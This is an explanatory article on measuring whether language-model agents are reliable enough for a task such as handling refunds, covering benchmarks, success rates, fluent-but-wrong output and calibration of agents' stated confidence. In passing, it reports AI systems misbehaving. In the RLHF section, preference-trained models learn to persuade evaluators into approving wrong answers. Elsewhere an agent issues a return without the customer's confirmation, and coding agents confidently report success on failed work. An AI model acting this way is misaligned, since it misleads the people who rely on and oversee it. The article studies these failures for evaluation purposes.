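# How to tell whether a language-model agent is reliable for a given task

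## What it means for an agent to be reliable for a particular task

A language-model agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that works in a loop. It reads an instruction, calls a tool (a database query, a web search, a command on a computer), reads the result and picks its next step, continuing until it stops. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only produces text, an agent also changes things, for example by issuing a refund or editing code in a file. Anyone who gives work to an agent needs to know how often those changes will be right, which can vary greatly between kinds of work.

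To do this, the model needs a *scaffold* (many engineers say "harness"), which is the software around it: prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" to mean the model and the scaffold working together.

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to stop. Its *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The *end state* is the condition of the database, files or other systems after the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory with a message that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

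### τ-bench and SWE-bench

Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. τ-bench and SWE-bench are two of the best known.

τ-bench simulates customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50, gave each a database, a written policy and a set of tools, and had a second language model play the customer. In one shop task a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and Davis, who is in debt, prefers whichever saves more. So there is one correct end state: a return of the bottle, worth $54.04, and no exchange. A program compares the final database with that goal and checks that the agent told Davis what each option would save. Charm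 earns nothing.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests programming with 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the fix that the developers accepted. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The grader runs the project's tests. At least one failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that older functions still work. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report 99.4% for the best system on 642 tasks from a successor benchmark, whose faulty tasks they had first repaired or removed.

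### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it at least sometimes, and reliable if it succeeds at a required rate on the tasks it will face. More exactly, reliability is the probability that a run on a task drawn from the *workload* meets the success criterion under stated conditions. The workload is the population of tasks the agent will face in a particular use, with their real frequencies.

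Two common measures of success over repeated runs are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%. A programmer who can generate three repairs and keep the one that passes the tests may care only about pass@3. A customer who asks for a refund gets only one run, which has a 75% chance of success.

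An agent's success can vary widely from task to task. *𝜏-knowledge*, a newer benchmark in Sierra's τ-bench family, tests agents on banking support. The leading model succeeded on 37.4% of tasks in a single run and on 20.6% when all four runs had to succeed. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, the model would succeed four times in a row on only about 2% of tasks. The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, with the agent nearly always succeeding on some and nearly always failing on others. Knowing this is more useful to an agent's owner than knowing the average, because the owner can assign the kinds of task the agent nearly always fails to a person.

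Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the term includes consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, the ability to predict failure and a limit on the harm done.

### The refund agent

For example, a shop might receive 2,000 refund requests a month and want an agent to handle them. Each request must end with the right amount refunded once to the right payment method if the policy allows a refund, and with no money moved if it doesn't. The owner requires this for 99% of requests, so up to 20 errors a month are tolerable.

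Those 20 errors are an average. If the agent's true success rate is exactly 99% and errors occur independently, the count would exceed 20 by chance in roughly four months out of ten, and a month with 25 errors would not be unusual. An owner who can never accept more than 20 errors in a month therefore needs an agent with a success rate above 99%.

### The form of a reliability claim

"The agent is reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim has this form:

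> Under these conditions, this model with this scaffold meets this success criterion on this workload at rate *r* or better, at a given confidence level.

For the shop, the statement might be that this dated version of the model, with the shop's own prompts and tools, reaches the correct end state on the shop's refund requests at least 99% of the time, at 95% confidence, in text chat, with nobody checking the result before the refund is paid. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws a similar list of requirements from the engineering of physical systems: a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. It also calls for a new test of whatever is affected when the owner changes a prompt, a policy, a tool or the model.

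Changing any one part of the claim can move the number by more than the one percentage point the shop has to spare.

A claim that an agent is reliable should name the model, including the dated version where one exists. Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 93.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold and at the same effort setting. The model can also change without the agent's owner doing anything, since some providers use one undated name for whatever version is current.

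The evidence on how much the scaffold matters is more mixed. Dan and colleagues ran three models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold gives the model a single command-line tool and kills any command after 30 seconds, and the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Between the best and worst scaffolds, scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a larger difference for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models tested, despite predicting that the scaffold would matter little for good models. On the harder questions in a set of general-assistant questions, its accuracy differed by 28 points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had a different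 browsing tool, so the design of the loop may not explain the whole gap.

The work closest to refunds gives the least certain numbers. On 15 shop tasks from τ-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, or four tasks, and estimates the noise from single runs at about half that. The shop should test the model with the scaffold it will use, and doesn't need to settle how much scaffolds matter in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that people comparing models should try several scaffolds, but for those deploying one particular system, the scaffold is part of what the test measures.

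A scaffold can also contain a checker, and the system can then score much higher than the model alone. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 block-stacking problems. When a program checked each plan and returned the faults for revision, the total rose to 88.

An agent's measured reliability depends on what counts as success. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench run despite breaking the rules, for example by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it, because the database looks the same either way. If the shop counts an unconfirmed return as an error, the success rate for the same runs can be lower.

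An agent's reliability depends on its workload. Suppose that the refund agent is right on 99.5% of routine requests and 95% of awkward ones, such as part-used gift cards or split payments. In a month with 1,800 routine and 200 awkward requests, it makes about 19 errors. If the mix shifts to 1,400 routine and 600 awkward requests after the holidays, the same agent makes about 37 errors. Larger changes in workload bring larger drops in reliability. Sierra reports that the best models routinely pass 80% on τ-bench's shop, airline and telecom tasks. In banking, where a task draws on 18.6 documents on average, the figure is 37.4%.

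The rate that an agent achieves in a test is an estimate, and the confidence level reflects how strict the owner is about ruling out luck. It is unrelated to how confident the agent sounds. The 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 comes from 638 successes in 642 tasks, and Dan and colleagues give a 95% interval from 98.4% to 99.8%. So even with only four failures in 642 tasks, the shop could not claim "99% or better" at that level, though it could comfortably claim "98% or better".

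The **conditions** include everything else that could affect the result, such as time limits, the state of the tools, the channel through which customers arrive, and the company that hosts the model. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* moved customer-service tasks from text to live speech. The best voice agents succeeded on 31–51% of tasks with clean audio, and on 26–38% when the simulated callers had background noise and bad lines and often interrupted. Text agents with step-by-step reasoning reached about 85%, but they also used different models, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, attributes each score on its *τ²-Bench* page to both the model and the provider running it.

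### How high the rate must be

Nothing about refunds makes 99% the right number. It depends on what an error costs and on whether anyone will catch it first.

If a person checks every refund before the money moves, the shop can use a worse agent. An agent that is right 95% of the time makes 100 errors in 2,000 requests, and a reviewer who catches 80 of them without spoiling any correct ones brings the total down to 20. This is why Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent with a 90% success rate may make a useful assistant but be unacceptable when it works unattended. But the shop then pays for 2,000 reviews a month, and it can rely on a worse agent only if it has evidence that the reviewer catches enough errors. Some checkers miss most errors. When GPT-4 itself judged the block-stacking plans in the experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so 100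 checks would have stopped only seven bad plans.

If nobody checks the agent's work, the success rate it needs depends on how much harm an error does. A refund that is five dollars too high costs the shop five dollars. A refund to a stranger's account may lose the shop the full amount and the customer, and take up hours of a manager's time. A single overall rate counts these errors equally, so an owner might reasonably accept 99% overall but set a much stricter limit on payments to the wrong person. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without supervision. The refund agent would make two errors a month at 99.9%, and about one every four years at 99.999%. Most shops would not pay for the higher rate, and probably should not.

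### What the owner has after a demonstration

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent demonstrates it on ten requests. The agent's replies are clear and polite, and they use the right terms. When the owner asks whether it handled the requests correctly, it says it is sure that it did. Every run ends without a crash or an error message. Many owners would buy the agent at this point, even though the supplier picked the requests and nobody has compared the ten end states with what the refund policy required.

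## Why fluent output is weak evidence of competence

If a new employee wrote replies as fluent as those in the supplier's demonstration, the owner could reasonably infer that the employee understood the refund policy. That inference is much weaker for a language model, because the model writes about equally well whether or not it has the facts right.

### How models learn to write well

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Grammar, tone and layout follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, so the model learns them thoroughly. But those documents don't contain the details of a particular customer's order, so a customer service agent has to get them from the shop's database. If it misreads a date or skips a query, it can still fluently write "We have refunded $40 to your card" when the right amount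 was $14.

Most developers then train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This rewards correctness only as far as the raters can recognise it. A rater who has one minute per answer and no access to the records will sometimes prefer a wrong answer that reads well, and the training makes such answers more likely.

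### Why readers trust good prose

Among people, fluent writing is partly a sign of knowledge. Someone who writes clearly about split payments has usually dealt with a few. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan argue that people routinely generalise from one skill to another in this way, and that they do the same with language models (MIT describes the work in *Large language models don't behave like people*).

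Good prose also used to take effort. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* reports an experiment by Atlassian, a workplace software company. Reviewers of an AI-polished proposal were 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in high effort, but 22% less likely to flag one of its flaws and 15% less likely to flag another. They spent 62% more time on the review, so skimming probably doesn't explain the missed flaws.

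In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), doctors took a lack of mistakes as a sign that a model had written a summary, and choppy sentences or a missing word as signs of a human author. These cues may help them guess who wrote a text, but they still have to check whether it is correct.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

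*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its prose. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups had exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others had trivia answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

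The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, which is the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer. Participants never saw this number. It allowed two comparisons between model and reader:

- The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the two kinds of confidence match actual accuracy. The measure is calibration error: sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these distances, giving fuller bins more weight. Zero is perfect.
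- The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Calibration error / AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.141 / 0.781 |
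| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.165 / 0.593 |
| Readers, explanations matched to internal confidence | 0.150 / 0.694 | 0.225 / 0.652 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers of GPT-4o's answers were nearly as well calibrated as the model, but they were no better than the other groups at picking out the wrong answers.

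In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers were more confident after longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest.

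The same experiment varied the wording, so that an explanation might begin with "I am sure" or "I am not sure". For the last row of the table, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and both gaps shrank. The improvement could be smaller in real use, because filtering only simulates matched wording and the researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure" and "not sure" to give good results on the same data. The matched wording helped participants judge when to doubt the model, but it did not help them answer the exam questions themselves.

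So the models had information about their own errors that was missing from their ordinary prose. The researchers suggest preference training as one possible cause, since people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations. Another is that a model may write its explanation to fit an answer it has already committed to. Neither cause has been confirmed. The participants were also mostly laypeople, judging short answers from models that are now old.

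### Training for approval

The best-known evidence that preference training makes the problem worse comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), but it needs a large correction. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. After preference training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

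Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during preference training. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original authors, in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, defend the setup as realistic because truncation is common and human raters don't have time to check long articles either.

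The critics are right that the 2024 figures don't fairly estimate what ordinary preference training does. But the evaluators had the stories and still accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned mainly to persuade. A model's prose can therefore become more convincing without its answers becoming more accurate, and evaluators may not notice.

### Specialists reading professional work

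Experts can also miss errors in AI output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each saw short functions with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether a function's result is right. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and experience made no detectable difference.

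One function returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it judged it incorrect. Plain-English comments on the assertions didn't help overall, and comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made the programmers more confident than no comment did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence about readers than about current models.

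Fluent writing can also hide errors in longer documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes legal judgments that models wrote for a Polish qualifying exam. The expert jury at first thought the judgments were formally correct, but they cited statutes that don't exist and their reasoning was incoherent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts a real lawsuit in which a lawyer filed invented precedents without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that when Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, the reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

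Specialists do better when they check the text against its sources. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), expert reviewers of AI-drafted drug documents found wrong onset times, a nonexistent dose-response relationship and omitted control-group results. But even careful reviewers check selectively. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts compared a system's answers with the papers being discussed, but only one set out to check its citations.

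Not all the errors that these people missed can be blamed on fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors more likely to accept bad advice, but found no study that had tested this directly. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the advice was just a category for each mammogram, with no prose. When the category was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced ones' from 80% to 20%. People evidently defer to a machine's advice for other reasons too. Whatever the reason, a reader's approval gives the shop's owner only weak evidence that a refund is right.

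### When the text does carry evidence

Bad output is more informative than good output. Wen and colleagues found that, before preference training, their model's errors were often easy to spot. For example, it would defend answer A at the start of an argument and answer B at the end. A refund reply that gives two different amounts is also suspect, because at least one of them must be wrong.

An explanation can also help by exposing a step that the reader can check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. Others saw a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, which was about as long as the reasoning. When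 the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63–80% of cases if they saw the list and in 30% if they saw the reasoning.

This is good evidence against long lists, but weaker evidence for explanations in general. Radiologists who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice just as rarely, in 25–31% of cases. The model's diagnoses were also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% versus 75%), which may explain part of the gain.

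The programmers in the assertion study got no such benefit from explanations, probably because a comment that paraphrases a line of code adds nothing to check the line against. A radiologist, by contrast, can compare a reasoning step with the scan. Likewise, if the refund agent writes that it approved a return because the parcel arrived 12 days ago and the policy allows 30, the owner can look up the delivery date in the shop's records. The owner can then judge the claim by that date rather than by how well it is written.

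### How far a well-written reply moves the odds

The value of a piece of evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the evidence appears when a claim is true as when it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose 98% of the agent's correct refund replies read well, and so do 95% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a well-written reply is then 98/95, or about 1.03. If the agent handles 90% of requests correctly, finding a reply well written raises the odds that it is correct from 9:1 to about 9.3:1, which is an increase in probability from 90% to about 90.3%.

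This agent makes 200 errors in a month of 2,000 requests. If the owner has a person check every badly written reply, that person will see 46 replies, of which 36 are correct and 10 are wrong, and the other 190 errors will go out unchecked because they are well written.

Careful reading by a specialist gives only somewhat stronger evidence. The programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, a ratio of about 1.4. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. They therefore let through 90% of correct outputs and 56% of planted errors, a ratio of 1.6. Approval from reviewers this accurate would raise the refund agent's 90% to about 93.5%, still below the 99% the shop needs.

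The supplier's demonstration is also weak evidence of competence. If the writing quality of each reply is independent of the others, an agent that got all ten refunds wrong would still have a 60% chance of producing ten well-written replies, compared with 82% for an agent that got all ten right.

Ten good replies make it unlikely that an agent's messages regularly break off in the middle or contradict themselves. They cannot rule out a refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong card, because the reply would look the same. Omissions are even harder to detect. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in a legal draft directs the reader to an authority it failed to mention, so the reader can find the gap only by redoing the research. Similarly, if the refund agent never checked whether the customer had already received a refund, its reply will be just as polite, and the owner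 will find the mistake only in the payment records.

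## What an agent's own confidence is worth

When the owner asked the supplier's agent whether it had handled the ten requests correctly, it said it was sure. It would be more useful for the agent to give a probability that each refund was correct, because the owner could check how good those probabilities were once the shop found out which refunds were correct.

This *stated confidence* is text the model writes, like the rest of its reply, and can differ a lot from the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

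### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

Suppose that the refund agent says "95%" after every one of 2,000 requests, and that it is right on 1,900 of them.

Calibration error, which compares confidence with the success rate bin by bin, has this formula:

> calibration error = Σ (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here all the runs fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the success rate are both 95%. The calibration error is 0, so the agent is perfectly calibrated.

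AUROC, the measure of discrimination, also needs a rule for ties. If c₁ is the confidence in a randomly chosen successful run and c₀ the confidence in a randomly chosen failed one, then

> AUROC = P(c₁ > c₀) + ½ P(c₁ = c₀)

The refund agent's two numbers are always equal, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

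> Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. At a stated confidence of 0.95, each correct refund contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one contributes (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. If 95% of the refunds are correct, the average is 0.0475.

The owner can tell from this agent's confidence that about 100 refunds are wrong, five times as many as the shop can tolerate, but not which ones. If someone checks 200 refunds, they will catch about ten errors, whichever 200 they pick.

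Suppose another agent also makes 100 errors, but reports 99% confidence on 1,800 requests, of which it gets 18 wrong, and 59% on the other 200, of which it gets 82 wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.88 and its Brier score is 0.033. Checking the 200 low-confidence requests would catch 82 errors and leave 18, which is within the shop's limit.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. An agent that always states its true average success rate *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for *p* = 95%. If an agent's Brier score is higher than *p*(1 − *p*), the owner would do better to ignore its individual estimates and use its average success rate.

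Lin, Lan and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the agent reports 94.5% confidence on the 1,800 routine requests and 99.5% on the 200 awkward ones, so it is more confident on the requests it handles worse. With a single bin from 90% to 100%, its calibration error is still 0, because its average confidence and its success rate are both 95%. With narrower bins, the error is 0.081. The AUROC is 0.12, which shows that the agent tends to be more confident when it fails than when it succeeds.

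AUROC also depends on how ties in confidence are counted. Rabanser and colleagues print the formula without the term that gives ties half credit, so an agent that always reports 95% confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), counting ties properly raised one AUROC from 0.870 to 0.919.

### How well coding agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. On average, the tasks required changes to 107 lines in four files. For each task, one copy of a model wrote a fix and another estimated the probability that the fix would succeed.

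The estimating copy worked at three points:

- Before the work, it saw the task description and could read the code but not run it.
- During the work, it saw the record so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished fix in place, but not the test results.

In a variant of the last condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
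|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC / calibration error / Brier score: | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 / 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.38 / 0.34 |
| After the work | 0.58 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.36 |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 0.55 / 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.24 / 0.26 |
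| Brier score for always stating the actual success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Every Brier score was also worse than the baseline in the last row, so a user who knew only each model's average success rate would have predicted better than the model. Of the estimates for failed tasks, 62% were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

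Some of this gap may come from flaws in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues later had to repair or remove faulty SWE-bench Pro tasks, so the tests may have rejected a few correct fixes. Such errors seem unlikely to explain most of a gap of 34 to 55 points.

Estimates the model made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than those it made afterwards, even though it had seen less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the model from the task's difficulty. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was finding the setting's exact name without outside documentation. After seeing the fix, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the fix failed. Something similar happened to the human readers of fluent explanations.

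The evidence for this difference is weak, however. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals are as wide. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, but 100 tasks are too few to establish it.

The models became less confident as they worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, ending below its actual success rate. But confidence fell by about the same amount on tasks the models succeeded at as on tasks they failed, so a user who stopped runs whenever the estimate dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

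Asking several models didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction (above or below 50%) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right.

### Asking for bugs, and recalibration

Telling the models to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. A model that reviews a fix in the ordinary way mostly lists its strengths. In one task, a fix that ultimately failed added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue retrieves. The ordinary reviewer judged the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still drop the field, and gave it 25%.

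A sceptical prompt can improve calibration by leading the model to find real faults, in which case its confidence should fall more on bad fixes than on good ones. The prompt can also help by lowering the model's confidence on all fixes, if that confidence was far too high to begin with. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on bad fixes and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests that both models found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. GPT's confidence fell by 12 and 11 points, so the prompt lowered it about equally on bad and good fixes.

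If all the estimates are too high, the owner can correct them without asking the model anything. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts each confidence to log odds, multiplies by one number, adds another, and converts back. The owner chooses the two numbers by fitting the results to runs whose outcomes are known. For GPT, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Asking the model to look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30 and cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

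Recalibration of this kind keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. Since GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, its recalibrated estimates were probably all fairly close to 35%. They would be accurate on average but nearly useless for choosing which fixes to check, like those of the refund agent that always reports 95%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows the same pattern in 554 decisions by GPT-4.1. Recalibrating the model's internal probabilities reduced its overconfidence from 44 percentage points to almost zero, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.644 to 0.623.

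In several other experiments, agents were overconfident but better than chance at ranking their own work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can be used for ranking, but must be recalibrated before it can be used as a probability. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models judge their own performance as embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, depending on the model and on what it had to judge. Because that range is so wide, an owner can't assume that a particular agent's confidence is useful.

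### Accepting work and learning from failure

Overconfidence matters most when an agent decides whether to try a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short Python task. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while predicting its successes perfectly would earn a model an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

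After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could see the whole history. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made more money because it began turning down the contracts it was less sure of, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its ability to tell which tasks it could do, as measured by AUROC, was somewhat better than chance from the start and did not improve.

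The models' decisions made sense given their estimates. A contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50%, and a model that estimates a higher chance than that for nearly every task will accept nearly all of them. All the models remained overconfident after nine contracts, despite feedback that they had failed about half the time. Those that learned to decline did so largely because they were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence led to a large drop in acceptances.

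Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 SWE-bench tasks, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. Then they slowly grew confident on the tasks they would fail too, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

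This is the opposite of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed in Claude Opus 4.5. The studies used different models, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy that read the record. Either difference could explain the opposite results, so an owner who changes the model or the way of asking can't assume that confidence will follow the same pattern as before.

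### Agreement between repeated runs

The owner can also judge an agent's confidence from its behaviour, by running it on the same task several times. If it reaches the same result each time, it is more likely to be right than if the results vary.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time. When it took four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time. On a subset of 100 questions, Mehta compared agreement with a rating from 0 to 100 that the model gave its own answer:

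| AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between five runs | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.739 |
| Stated confidence | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.481 |

Combining the two signals was no better than using agreement alone. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the models were then right on 87–88% of the questions they answered, up from 74–82%, but they answered only 54–62% of all the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by about one point.

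Counting sequences of actions has an obvious weakness. If one run takes a single extra step, it counts as completely different. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, compare decisions made in the same situation instead:

1. Run the agent ten times on the same task, each time from the same starting point.
2. Find the situations that several runs passed through, even if they reached them at different steps. A situation includes what the agent has already found out.
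3. For each shared situation, take every pair of runs and calculate the share of pairs that chose the same next action. If five runs look around the room and five walk to the counter, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 0.44. A situation that only one run reached scores 0.
4. Multiply each score by the number of runs that reached the situation, add up the results, and divide by the total number of actions in all ten runs.

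On household, app and shopping tasks, this measure predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence. The 95% intervals, 0.79–0.84 and 0.74–0.80, overlap slightly. A task counted as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so the measure predicts whether the agent can usually do a task rather than whether a particular run went well.

Ma and colleagues also tested Mehta's count of different sequences, which scored 0.632 on average, well below stated confidence. It was close to chance on the app tasks, probably because those runs are so long that nearly every one has a different sequence. So Mehta's finding that agreement works better than stated confidence holds for short question-answering tasks, but may not hold for longer ones without a better measure of agreement.

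Repeated runs also cost more, and doing them on a live system is unsafe. If the refund agent handles a real request three times, it may pay the customer three times. The shop would have to give each run its own copy of the database, because a refund left by an earlier run would change the task.

### When every run makes the same mistake

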